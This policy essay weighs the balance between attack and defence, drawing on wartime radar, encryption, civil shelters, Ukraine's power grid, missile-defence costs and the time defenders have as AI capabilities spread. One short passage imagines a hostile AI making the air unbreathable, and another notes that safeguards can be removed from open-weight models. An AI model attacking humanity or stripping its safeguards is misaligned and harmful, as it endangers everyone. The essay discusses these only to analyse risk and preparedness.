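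Their worst case is the wars of China's Three Kingdoms period, which ended in AD 280. By their figures, these wars killed about 38 million people, or 19 per cent of the world's population. That exceeds Bostrom's 15 per cent threshold for devastation, and the wars were fought without gunpowder. The estimate is very uncertain and covers decades of fighting. Tabarrok's graph starts too late to include these wars.

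### Adaptation, and attackers who need no defence

Tabarrok later added a second argument, in *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance*, about what happens after the balance shifts. He compares fears of easy attack to the "peak oil" forecasts of the early 2000s, which projected rising prices but ignored the substitutes people would find. If oil goes from $100 to $200 a barrel and a plastics maker can use vegetable oil for $150, it pays at most $150. Similarly, if $10,000 worth of drones can destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy will buy any countermeasure that works and costs less than the carrier, so $10 billion is only an upper limit on what the drones can cost it. Owners can therefore afford to spend more on protecting more valuable targets.

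His historical example is the assassination of American presidents. In the nineteenth century guns were inaccurate at long range, so an assassin had to get close. Accurate rifles removed that difficulty, but the Secret Service responded with armoured cars and bulletproof glass, and assassinations did not become common. The example is fair, but presidents gave up open cars only after a man with a rifle killed John F. Kennedy in one in 1963. Defence could catch up after that attack because a country can lose a president and still adapt.

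The upper limit is reassuring only if the defender could bear a loss that large, and for a weapon that can end civilisation, that loss is civilisation itself. One reader of the essay objected to its assumption that countermeasures will be cheap. Another argued that opponents can stay in balance when the advantage shifts slowly compared with the time they need to adapt, but that a large, rapid shift can let one side win permanently. O'Keefe similarly argues that many states have wiped out or absorbed their neighbours, and that it did not help the losers when the winner later met an equally strong opponent.

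The first mechanism, that attackers must also defend themselves, explains why rivals might stay equally powerful, but they can still both become able to destroy each other. It also applies only to attackers with something to protect. Wei Dai, another commenter on Tabarrok's essay, pointed out that a person who wants to destroy the world with a bioweapon is not also a defender. David Manheim added that if the mechanism does explain the past, people should worry more about biology, where it fails.

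O'Keefe applies this to a hostile AI that no longer needs human labour. It could make the air unbreathable without having to protect itself, while people would need sealed environments to survive. Human attackers have usually wanted the land, the workers or breathable air afterwards, so past wars are poor evidence about an attacker that wants none of these.

Marcel D, also replying to Tabarrok, suggested that the balance between states might stay the same while the balance for individuals changes enormously. States have grown more destructive, but their strength relative to each other needn't change. A lone killer with a rapid-fire gun or explosives can kill far more people in a few minutes than one with a sword could, and lone killers don't hold each other in check. A few hundred deaths barely change a graph of world war deaths, so this trend wouldn't show up there until one person could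 kill millions.

### The bomber and the radar chain

In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former and future prime minister, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". His speech, published as *A Fear for the Future* (1932), argued that no realistic number of aircraft could defend a large town. Bombers would fly at 20,000 feet or higher, and fighters would have to search sectors of up to hundreds of cubic miles, perhaps in cloud or fog. He said the only defence was to kill the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed one's own.

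Baldwin had little faith in controls either. Countries had agreed in 1925 not to use gas, but people on the Continent were still learning how to survive gas attacks. He expected any desperate country to break a ban on bombing, and he noted that even if every air force disappeared, civil aircraft could carry bombs. He wanted governments to study whether they could control civil aviation, but he admitted that nobody quite knew what "international control" meant.

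Baldwin's claim about the bomber became conventional wisdom. According to Airminded's *It's that quote again* (2019), the parties disagreed only about its implications. Baldwin thought Britain needed as many military aircraft as its rivals, while Labour thought such an arms race was futile.

Radar then undermined the calculation. Early in 1935 the Air Ministry asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt whether radio waves could serve as a death ray. They couldn't, but within weeks his team showed that radio could detect an aircraft. When an MP asked Baldwin in March 1936 whether better defences had made his statement untrue, he reported "valuable progress" but refused to give details, according to the UK parliamentary record, *Air Defence*.

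By the summer of 1940 Britain had 20 long-range radar stations and 30 smaller ones. World History Encyclopedia's *Dowding System* gives the range of the larger type as 60 to 100 miles. The RAF Benevolent Fund notes that the larger stations had trouble detecting low-flying aircraft, so the smaller ones were used for that. Reports went by underground telephone line to the headquarters of Fighter Command, which sent squadrons to meet the raid. Fighters could therefore wait on the ground, with rested pilots, until they were told where to go, instead of searching the sky.

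The control system mattered as much as the radar. RUSI's *Force Integration in 1940* quotes Winston Churchill as saying that the superiority of Britain's fighters would have been "fruitless" without the control system. The system was also hard to disable, because 24 mobile units could replace damaged stations. By 15 August 1940 the German air commander Hermann Göring doubted that attacking the radar sites was worth continuing, since none of those attacked so far was out of action. He turned to bombing cities instead, according to the RAF Museum's *RADAR*.

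All this took a little over five years from the first experiment, and it helped stop Germany from winning daylight control of the air over Britain. But it did not keep bombs off the cities. At night, controllers could send a fighter to roughly the right area, but the pilot usually couldn't see the bomber. German raids killed about 40,000 British civilians between September 1940 and May 1941.

Baldwin was right that bombers would get through, but wrong to predict in the same speech that they would wipe out European civilisation. The raids killed fewer than one in a thousand of Britain's people. Radar was only part of the reason, because each bomb of 1940 could destroy only a small part of a city. A defence that lets many attackers through can still be worth having if each one does limited harm.

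### Public-key encryption

Encryption is a much better case for defence. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, perhaps by courier. That was impractical for a shop with a million customers it had never met. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way round the problem, and a year later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented the system called RSA. Each RSA user has a public key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and a private key, which is needed to unlock it. The public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and an attacker who could find those primes could work out the private key. Multiplying the primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is extremely hard for an ordinary computer.

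The cost-exchange ratio for encryption is very different from that of missiles and interceptors. Doubling the length of an RSA key from 1,024 to 2,048 bits makes it less than ten times slower to use but, by standard estimates, billions of times harder to break. So when computers became faster for everybody, defenders gained more than attackers, because they could use longer keys.

Encryption still took a long time to spread. Netscape brought it to ordinary shoppers in the mid-1990s by building encrypted connections into its web browser. The US government classed strong encryption as a munition, and its export rules held back this defence by keeping full-strength versions from most foreign users until about 2000. The share of web pages loaded over an encrypted connection reached half only around 2017, four decades after RSA.

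Encryption protects a message in transit, but it doesn't protect someone who types a password into a fake website or whose computer an intruder already controls. Ransomware gangs also use public-key encryption, locking a victim's files with a public key and demanding money for the private one. The defender's advantage also depends on nobody finding a fast way to recover the primes. A large quantum computer could do this, so organisations have begun replacing today's systems.

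This history complicates Tabarrok's evidence about the internet. The balance shifted greatly in favour of people who wanted to keep messages private. Losses to crime stayed tolerable partly because banks and shops moved online only once they could protect themselves reasonably well. Had attackers kept the advantage, there would be less commerce on the internet, but the share of it lost to crime might be much the same. A steady rate of loss is therefore compatible with a large shift in either direction. It is also weak evidence about pandemics, because people can't stop breathing the way a bank can withdraw a service it can't secure.

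### When one success is enough

Air defence can work by wearing the attacker down. Suppose fighters and guns destroy one bomber in ten on every raid. After ten raids, the attacker has lost about two-thirds of its original force, and few air forces could sustain such losses. But if each bomber carries a nuclear bomb, nine out of ten still get through on the first raid, and there may be no second. This is why Baldwin's sentence became much more frightening after 1945, even though defences had improved.

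No past war has killed everyone, but some philosophers doubt that this is evidence of safety, since nobody would be alive to record such a war. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2010 that history gives no basis for confident estimates of the probability of events that would certainly extinguish humanity. Thomas (2024) disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. He imagines people who know that a volcanic eruption would have ended life on Earth, so they could not find one in their past. Their long survival is still evidence that eruptions are rare, because it would have been unlikely if eruptions were common. Similarly, someone who has seen a coin land tails a thousand times can conclude that it rarely lands heads.

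Thomas's argument is persuasive for a risk that stays constant, and it means that Tabarrok can count quiet centuries in his favour. But six centuries is too short to rule out a substantial risk. By a standard rule of thumb, n years without an event rule out only yearly risks above about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. For 600 years that is 0.5 per cent a year, which would add up to a 39 per cent chance over a century. The 77 years without a nuclear war since the Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb in 1949 rule out only risks above about 4 per cent a year. The true risks may be far lower, but we can't tell from the quiet years alone.

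New weapons also change the risk, so data from earlier years may not apply at all. The pseudonymous writer gwern, replying to Tabarrok, gives the example of nuclear bombs with yields of many gigatons and "salted" bombs designed to leave land radioactive for a long time. He says there is no serious scientific doubt that a state could build them. They do not appear on any graph of war deaths because no sane government has a use for them, and fewer than ten governments have been in a position to choose whether to build them. Their absence reflects the restraint of people who had to live in the same world afterwards, and is no evidence of how well defences would work against Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, who have never had such weapons.

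## How well can people, cities and power grids be protected from missiles and drones?

On 13 April 2024 Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles, 30 cruise missiles and 170 slow drones at Israel. According to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), about half of the ballistic missiles failed on their own, and Israeli and American defences stopped most of the rest. About ten warheads hit their targets, which included two air bases and a radar site. They did very little harm, mainly because air bases are hard to damage.

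A city is harder to protect than an army. Ten warheads hitting crowded apartment blocks would be a disaster. An army can keep its aircraft in concrete shelters, move its launchers and train people to repair a runway in hours, but a city can't move or hide. Its people have to go out to work and buy food, and its power, water and heat come from a few exposed sites. Kyiv has about three million people and three large heat-and-power plants, according to Mediafax's *Ucraina se grăbește să-și asigure aprovizionarea cu energie înainte de venirea iernii*. A power cut also disrupts water pumps, telephone networks and hospitals.

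A country too weak to defeat an army can threaten civilians instead. North Korea's long-range missiles are probably too inaccurate to destroy hardened military sites, so the American Physical Society expects that it would aim them at large targets such as cities. A single warhead on a big American city could kill a million people. North Korea could not win a war against the United States, but that threat may deter the United States from starting one. American intelligence analysts think this is the weapons' main purpose.

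*AI and Cheap Weapons* applies the same logic to insect-sized drones that nobody has built yet. If an attacker couldn't use a swarm to disable a country's military command and so prevent retaliation, they could hide the drones in a city and threaten the inhabitants. The essay calculates that a 20-foot shipping container could hold more than 20 million of them. The drones are speculative, but the incentive is real, because hardening only the armed forces leaves civilians as the best target.

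### Shelters

Switzerland has probably done more than any other country to protect people where they live. Since the 1960s it has required property owners to build shelters under new homes or pay towards public ones. It now has around nine million places, roughly one for every resident. For years the payment was between 400 and 800 francs a place. At 800 francs, nine million places would cost about 7 billion francs, less than 1 per cent of Switzerland's current annual output. Many shelters cost more than 800 francs a place to build, but the country spread the work over sixty years, and putting a reinforced cellar under a new building is much cheaper than putting one under an old building.

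Finland has shelter space for about 4.8 million of its 5.6 million people. Many of the shelters serve as car parks, sports halls or storage rooms in peacetime, and their owners must be able to get them ready within 72 hours.

A standard Swiss shelter should withstand a blast pressure of one bar, about three times what it takes to wreck an ordinary house, and has a filter against gas and radioactive dust. It protects well against fallout, most near misses, and a nuclear explosion some kilometres away. It won't save people close to a nuclear explosion, and a direct hit from even a conventional missile can kill people in a reinforced room, as happened in the Israeli city of Petah Tikva in June 2025.

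The United States considered a national shelter programme but abandoned the idea. In 1957 the government's Gaither committee proposed spending about $25 billion on fallout shelters, around 5 per cent of a year's national output, and President Eisenhower declined. In 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress for $207 million, mostly to find, mark and stock suitable space in existing buildings. A bill to subsidise new shelters passed the House of Representatives in 1963 but failed in the Senate the following year. The marked spaces would have reduced deaths from fallout, but most of them offered little protection against blast.

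Switzerland and Finland have shown that a rich country can afford shelters for nearly everyone. But shelters protect people only while they are inside, and they may have little time to get there. A missile from North Korea would take about 40 minutes to reach Boston, while a ballistic missile fired at Kyiv can arrive within minutes. Air-raid alerts in Ukraine can last for hours, and a city could not keep running if its people spent every alert underground. People also cannot stay in shelters for long if the water and heating fail.

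### Ukraine's power grid

Russia had carried out 5,796 strikes on Ukraine's energy grid by February 2026, according to a study summarised in UA.News' *Russia has carried out nearly 5,800 attacks on Ukraine's power grid*. No other modern power system has faced such a long campaign, so Ukraine's experience is the best available evidence of how much bombardment civilian infrastructure can withstand.

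Ukraine had 38 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity in 2021. Russia at first attacked mainly the transmission network, which engineers could repair fairly easily, writes a columnist in Rzeczpospolita's *Ukraińska energetyka po najtrudniejszej zimie od wybuchu wojny. Jakie wnioski?* Later it went after the power stations too, and by the middle of 2024 only about 12 GW still worked. Repairs raised that to 17.6 GW before the winter of 2025–26, but new attacks brought it below 10 GW. Winter demand could reach 18 GW, and imports from the European Union could supply only about 2. (UA.News gives a slightly higher low point, of 10.5 to 12 GW.)

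On the lower figure, Ukraine had lost the use of about three-quarters of its pre-war capacity. Bombing caused only part of that loss, as Russian troops had also occupied some plants, including Zaporizhzhia, the largest nuclear power station in Europe.

Ukraine's air force generally reported shooting down or jamming 80 to 90 per cent of Russia's long-range drones in 2025. It did much worse against ballistic missiles, stopping well under half in some months. Even a good rate leaves a lot of damage when the raids are large. If the defence stops 85 per cent of 500 drones, 75 get through. *AI and Cheap Weapons* points out that in an earlier campaign Russia knocked out a third of Ukraine's grid in a week, even though only 20 per cent of its drones survived. That campaign was in October 2022, and cruise missiles did some of the damage.

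In the winter of 2025–26 Russia also began sending massed missiles and drones at one place at a time, instead of striking all over Ukraine to stretch its air defences. This overwhelmed the local defences, and power systems collapsed in Kyiv, Kharkiv, Dnipro and Zaporizhzhia. The attacker in Garfinkel and Dafoe's invasion model gets through a thin defence in the same way.

Concrete around the large transformers at key substations was the most effective protection. Ten of these substations carry more than half of the electricity Ukraine uses from its nuclear plants. Polityuk (2026), in *Explainer-How attacks on Ukraine’s nuclear power substations could cause a total blackout*, cites an energy expert in Kyiv who said that Russia had attacked substations far from the reactors at least 60 times. The protected transformers had survived, and the attacks had damaged only auxiliary equipment, which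 crews could usually repair in a couple of days.

That was in January 2026, but one attack in February halved the output of the nuclear plants, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia turns to new tactics to destroy Ukraine’s energy grid this winter*. Rzeczpospolita's columnist writes that Russia left the reactors alone but destroyed costly equipment that connects them to consumers and takes a long time to replace. The weapon seems to explain the difference, since the concrete stops drones but not ballistic missiles. The concrete was still worth building because Russia has far fewer ballistic missiles than drones, and having to use them on substations leaves fewer for other targets.

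Power lines are too long to encase in concrete, and by October 2026 Russia was attacking lines and pylons with a new warhead designed for the purpose. Ukraine relies on repairing them quickly. Crews can restore a damaged line in about 24 hours, but only if they have spare parts. Strikes had shut down Ukraine's steel industry, and its largest steel company warned that the supply of material for new pylons was becoming critical. On 7 November President Zelensky said that Ukraine was generating more electricity than it used, according to Outlook India's *Russia's Target Is More Than Electricity*, but damage to substations and lines still caused serious shortages in Kyiv and several regions.

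Small, scattered generators should be harder to destroy than three big plants, but Ukraine has built too few to test this. Businesses and housing associations bought most of the existing ones. Olena Pavlenko, who heads an energy research group in Kyiv, told reporters that small generators would not cover the capital's needs in the coming winter. She also warned that Russia's new jet-powered drones are cheap enough to use against smaller and more dispersed targets. Dispersal works by splitting the power supply among many targets that are each hardly worth a weapon, so it works less well as weapons get cheaper.

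Ukraine's grid kept running because of its concrete protection, its stocks of spare equipment, and repair crews who worked quickly and often in danger. But the attacks left hundreds of thousands of people without heat and hot water for weeks in temperatures below minus 20 degrees, and the World Bank put the long-term cost of rebuilding the energy sector at about $91 billion. Ukraine's allies paid for much of the protection and repairs, and Russia was using conventional warheads. The campaign is evidence that a hardened grid can survive years of heavy attack, though with great harm to people. Many people expected a worse outcome in 2022, although most would want better protection than this.

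### Nitze's test for missile defence

In February 1985 Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Ronald Reagan, set two conditions for the space-based missile shield that Reagan hoped to build. First, the shield had to be able to survive an attack, because a fragile one would tempt an enemy to destroy it at the start of a war. Second, it had to be cost-effective at the margin. Adding more defence had to be cheaper than adding the missiles to overcome it, or the other side would just build more missiles. The ratio between these two costs is called the cost-exchange ratio.

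The United States has spent more than $400 billion on defence against ballistic missiles since 1957. Its only system for protecting the mainland against intercontinental missiles has 44 interceptors, based in Alaska and California and designed to collide with warheads in space. The American Physical Society concluded that American capabilities against a fairly modest threat, either one missile from North Korea or ten in quick succession, are low and will probably stay low for 15 years.

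Decoys are a large part of the reason long-range missiles are hard to intercept. A warhead spends 20 to 30 minutes of its flight in space, where there is no air to slow light objects, so a balloon coated in aluminium follows the same path as the warhead. The attacker can release many such balloons and put the warhead inside one. The air strips the balloons away only in the last ten seconds or so, too late for a defence that covers more than a small area.

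Operators would fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be a warhead. With 44 interceptors, they could target about ten objects, so a single missile with ten convincing decoys could use up the whole stock. Each interceptor costs about $70 million, so destroying one decoy balloon would cost around $300 million.

If the defence fires four interceptors at each missile, ten missiles without any decoys would also saturate it by using up the stock. In 20 tests since 1999, interceptors hit their targets 11 times, a rate of 55 per cent. At that rate, if each shot succeeds or fails independently, four shots have a 96 per cent chance of stopping any one missile, but the defence has only a 66 per cent chance of stopping all ten. These assumptions favour the defence, because the tests were scripted and a design flaw or a good decoy could make all four shots fail together.

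The system does badly on Nitze's first condition too. It depends on a chain of radars, some of them within range of North Korea's shorter-range missiles. An attacker could also blind the radars by exploding a nuclear weapon above the atmosphere. A one-megaton explosion at an altitude of 400 kilometres would fill a region more than 400 kilometres across with electrically charged gas, and the main tracking radars could not detect objects in or behind it.

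Israel's Iron Dome, which supporters of missile defence often cite, reportedly destroys 80 to 90 per cent of the rockets it engages, but its task is easier than stopping nuclear missiles. The rockets are short-range and carry the equivalent of about 10 kilograms of TNT, and the interceptors meet them inside the atmosphere, where light decoys don't work. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome A Scientific Assessment* also rejects the comparison. I think the bigger difference is in the stakes, because a defence that misses one in ten small rockets still saves many lives but would lose a city if the weapons were nuclear warheads.

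### What would a shield in space cost?

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a shield against missile attack from any country, a project now known as Golden Dome. Its most ambitious part would put interceptors in orbit to hit missiles during the boost phase, the three to five minutes when their engines are burning. A missile is then bright, relatively slow and still carrying its decoys, so one hit disposes of the warheads and decoys together. But it is difficult for an interceptor to reach the missile before the engines burn out.

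An interceptor in a low orbit is over any given launch site only briefly, so a country needs many of them to keep a few in range at every moment. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports figures from the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates costs for the US Congress. To take two shots at each of ten missiles, the United States would need 20 interceptors within range, which would require 7,800 in orbit. They cost $22 million each on average. Thin air at that height drags them down after about five years, so the country would have to buy roughly 30,000 over 20 years. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a full system of this kind would cost about $1.2 trillion, including $743 billion, or about 60 per cent, for the space layer.

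These figures allow a rough version of Nitze's second test. The constellation costs $743 billion for a salvo of ten missiles. If an adversary added an eleventh and the constellation grew in proportion, the United States would need about 780 more satellites in orbit, at a cost of about $74 billion over 20 years. The exchange would favour the defence only if the extra missile cost the adversary more than that, and no missile costs anywhere near as much. Cheaper satellites or faster interceptors would change the result only if they cut the cost by a factor of hundreds. The estimate somewhat understates the value of the defence, because the same satellites could also engage missiles launched at the same moment from a distant part of the world.

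Counting the lives a shield could save strengthens the case for building one, but less than one might hope. US government agencies commonly value the prevention of one death at about $13 million, so preventing a million deaths is worth $13 trillion. If losing a city would kill a million people, a $1.2 trillion shield would pay for itself by cutting the chance of that loss by about nine percentage points. That would be a reasonable purchase if the adversary could never have more than ten missiles. But an adversary who can build another ten could wipe out the shield's value for a tiny fraction of what it cost, so a defence can fail Nitze's test even when it is worth far more than its price.

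The Congressional Budget Office says Russia or China could overwhelm the Golden Dome missile defence system with the missiles they already have. Even for an attack from a country like North Korea, it says only that the system could "fully engage" the attack. It notes, in a passage quoted in *Cost estimate for 'Golden Dome' missile defense system balloons to $1.2 trillion*, that this is not the same as defeating it.

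The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* reports that the Pentagon puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion over ten years, and that Michael Guetlein, the general in charge, said the budget office is "not estimating what I'm building". In September 2026 he described a narrower first goal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). By 2028 the programme would connect existing systems to defend against a limited attack by a rogue state or a surprise strike on the country's leaders. Newer technology would follow by 2035.

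Golden Dome may never include interceptors in space. Guetlein told lawmakers that the programme won't produce them unless it can do so affordably (MeriTalk, *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years*). Twelve companies were competing to develop prototypes, with flight tests due to start in 2027, but the Pentagon has dropped SpaceX and several others from parts of the competition (Interfax-Ukraine, *Пентагон виключив SpaceX із проєкту розробки супутників-перехоплювачів системи ПРО "Золотий купол"*). Funding is also uncertain. In November officials were still aiming for a first working capability by the summer of 2028 (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026), but senators had objected to how the programme was funded and wanted an independent cost estimate.

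China tried to intercept a missile from a satellite in October 2026, the first publicly known attempt by any country. The Korea Times' *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the projectile hit. The same kind of weapon could threaten satellites, so if two rival countries put missile defences in orbit, each system will be within reach of the other. That makes Nitze's first condition harder to meet.

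A limited defence may still be useful, because it could stop one or two missiles launched by accident and might deter a country from a very small attack. The Atlantic Council argues for a better defence partly because even a moderate attack would overwhelm the present 44 interceptors. However, the American Physical Society notes that a defence against nuclear missiles gives decisive protection only once it is nearly perfect, while its effects on the arms race begin at once. Russia, for example, has already announced a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, both of which would bypass defences designed for ballistic missiles.

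### Cheap drones and cheaper interceptors

Cost is also a problem in defending against long-range drones, though the sums are much smaller. Most public estimates put the price of a Shahed-type drone, an Iranian design that Russia now builds in large quantities, between $20,000 and $50,000. A modern Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million. Guetlein told senators that firing multimillion-dollar interceptors at cheaper threats can't work in the long run, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*.

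Ukraine looked for cheaper ways to stop Russian drones. Jamming is the cheapest, because one transmitter can mislead many drones that navigate by satellite, but Russia responded with antennas that are harder to jam. Machine guns on pickup trucks also cost very little per drone, but Russian operators began to fly their drones higher, out of range. Larger anti-aircraft guns still work, but each protects only a small area.

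The biggest change in 2025 was the interceptor drone, a small, fast aircraft that chases a larger drone and rams it or explodes beside it. Typical models cost a few thousand dollars. In mid-2025 Zelensky set a target of up to 1,000 a day.

Russia launched roughly 50,000 long-range drones at Ukraine in 2025, including decoys. At $35,000 each, they would have cost about $1.75 billion, though the total would be lower because decoys are cheaper. The table gives the cost of stopping all of them with each of three weapons. The prices are rounded from public estimates, and the number of shots is an assumption.

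| Weapon | Price per shot | Shots per drone destroyed | Cost per drone destroyed | Cost for 50,000 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot interceptor | $4 million | 1 | $4 million | $200 billion |
| Laser-guided rocket | $30,000 | 1.5 | $45,000 | $2.25 billion |
| Interceptor drone | $3,000 | 3 | $9,000 | $450 million |

Using Patriots for everything would cost about as much as Ukraine's economy produces in a year, and the manufacturer makes only around 600 of the missiles annually. With guided rockets, the two sides would spend similar amounts. With interceptor drones, the defender would spend about a quarter of what the attacker does. It could even miss ten times for each success and still spend slightly less per drone than Russia. (None of this includes radars or crews, which would raise the defender's bill considerably.)

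Whether an interceptor is worth firing also depends on the damage it would prevent. Suppose a drone has an even chance of destroying a $3 million transformer. The expected loss is $1.5 million, so a $45,000 defence is worthwhile even though it costs more than the drone. A $4 million Patriot costs more than the expected loss of the transformer, but a blackout would also harm the people who use the electricity. If losing the transformer cut off 100 megawatts for two months, and each kilowatt-hour not supplied did $1 of harm, the damage would be about $144 million. An even chance of that is an expected loss of $72 million, which easily justifies firing the Patriot, provided that the defender won't need it the next day for a ballistic missile that nothing else can stop.

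Tabarrok's argument that owners will pay to protect valuable things therefore fits this case quite well. Ukraine faced a bad cost ratio, had a strong reason to improve it, and did so within about three years. But Russia kept adapting too, and by October 2026 it was using large numbers of jet-powered drones, which were not widespread a year earlier. They are faster and more precise than propeller-driven ones, and Ukraine struggled to shoot them down. The Kyiv Independent reports that new Ukrainian interceptors were getting better results but needed more time to reach large-scale production.

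Autonomy could make defence either more or less expensive relative to attack. A drone that navigates on its own has no signal to jam, and *AI and Cheap Weapons* argues that defenders would have to shoot down drones they can now mislead, which costs more. Kallenborn, in *Swords and Shields*, expects defensive autonomous weapons to be cheaper than offensive ones, because they don't need to travel and can operate on ground the defender knows. Prices in Ukraine support him so far. A Shahed has to carry a heavy warhead for hundreds of kilometres, while an interceptor needs only a small charge and enough fuel for a short chase.

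That short range is also the interceptor's main weakness, because Ukraine needs interceptors, crews and radar near every town and substation it wants to protect, while Russia can aim all of a night's drones at one of them.

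## How long do defences take to build, and how long is there?

Ukraine needed about three years to find a cheap defence against Russia's drones. It had that much time because no single raid could destroy the country. An engineered pandemic might leave no time to learn from the first attack, so the defences would have to be in place beforehand.

### Two clocks

Suppose that an AI able to help amateurs make a dangerous pathogen appears today. If many people can use it 12 months from now, but the defence takes 48 months to build, society is exposed for 36 months.

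If work on a defence begins s months after a capability appears, the defence takes b months to build out, and access to the capability becomes wide a months after it appears, then the exposed time is s + b − a months. If work begins before the capability appears, s is negative. If the exposed time is zero or less, the defence arrives in time.

| Change | Work starts (s) | Build-out (b) | Wide access (a) | Months exposed |
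|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 48 | 12 | 36 |
| Start a year earlier | −12 | 48 | 12 | 24 |
| Delay access by a year | 0 | 48 | 24 | 24 |
| Build in three-quarters of the time | 0 | 36 | 12 | 24 |
| All three | −12 | 36 | 24 | 0 |

Each change saves a year, but some are harder to make than others. An early start requires somebody to foresee the threat and pay for protection against a weapon that doesn't exist yet. Delaying access requires some kind of control, though only a temporary one. The delay also gives every defence more time, whereas a faster vaccine factory does nothing for the power grid.

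Exposure does not always lead to disaster. If the chance of a catastrophic attack were 5 per cent a year, the risk would be about 14 per cent over 36 months of exposure and about 10 per cent over 24 months. Most defences also start helping before they are complete. If protection spread evenly over the 48 months and attackers struck at random, the 36 months would be only as dangerous as 13.5 months with no protection. Real attackers can often pick targets that are still unprotected, so the true figure is between 13.5 and 36 months.

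### How long until access is wide?

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time it takes widely available AI models to catch up with the best ones an "adaptation buffer". During that time, society knows roughly what bad actors will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Toner was replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous AI away from malicious actors by tracking chips, securing models and adding safeguards.

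Toner's argument depends on the difference between a frontier target and a fixed-capability target. A rule about the most advanced systems in the world covers, and will continue to cover, only a few companies with enormous computing clusters. A rule about a fixed ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox, has to cover more people every year because that ability keeps getting cheaper. Toner asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

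Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is limited nonproliferation, such as waiting some months or years before releasing an open version of a new model. The other is better forecasting, which lets defenders start before the capability arrives. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens. A defence that takes 48 months to build, if started then, would be ready in 2029.

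In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked what it cost for AI to reach a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming. Between April 2024 and November 2025 the price fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year. At that rate, a job that costs $10,000 today would cost between $100 and $400 in two years. Better algorithms accounted for a factor of about three a year, and cheaper hardware and competition for the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the algorithmic part on the science test at 3.22 times a year, with a wide 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.54 to 6.75.

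Gundlach and colleagues also found that the price of achieving the highest scores on the science test fell 31-fold a year, while the price of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. If that pattern is general, the newest abilities fall in price fastest, which would leave defenders less time to prepare. Meanwhile, the cost of running the very best models rose.

These are prices for using a model. Training one from scratch is also getting cheaper, but nobody is sure how quickly. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a common estimate, that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts the fall at sixtyfold. If chip prices stayed constant, the cost of a $100 million training run would fall to $1 million in about 50 months at the slower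 rate and in less than 14 at the faster one. A defence that took 48 months to build would be ready just in time at the slower rate, but almost three years late at the faster one.

Most attackers won't need to train a model of their own, because companies publish open-weight models that anyone can download, run and modify. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall copies that have been downloaded. The lag between the leading closed models and open-weight ones is therefore the most direct measure of how long defenders have to prepare.

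In 2026 open models lagged behind closed ones by several months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months since January on its general index of capability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier on hacking skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares this with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Alexander Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* reported a similar lag for the newer GLM-5.3.

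The real gap may be wider than the general index suggests. Developers can tune their models to well-known tests, and *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The best open models are also too big for most people to run. One of them, Kimi K3, takes up about 1.5 terabytes and has a suggested set-up of 64 or more specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Models that fit on a single chip are further behind, though according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that run on consumer hardware match the frontier within a year or less.

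But an attacker with a little money can rent the hardware. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with a leading closed model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek. Attackers can also get a model early through theft or a leak. Someone put Meta's Llama model online a week after the company began sharing it with researchers.

With a buffer of four to seven months, the 48-month defence in the example would leave society exposed for 41 to 44 months. That estimate is probably too long for biological attacks, because a person with a helpful AI still needs a laboratory, materials and practice. It may be about right for attacks that use only software.

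### Vaccines

Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus. The first volunteer got an injection on 16 March. A trial with 30,000 people began in July and produced its main result in November. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 342 days after the genome was published. Britain had authorised the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech 326 days after publication.

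Design took two days because scientists had already spent years studying RNA vaccines and the spike proteins of related coronaviruses. Most of the remaining time went on testing. The large trial could not finish until enough volunteers, around 150 in Moderna's plan, had caught Covid in daily life. Governments saved many months by paying companies to make doses before tests had shown whether the vaccines worked.

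Vaccinating people against Covid-19 took longer than developing and authorising the vaccines. About half the world's population had completed a first course a little over a year after the first authorisation. In the poorest countries, fewer than one person in ten had received a single dose by the end of 2021.

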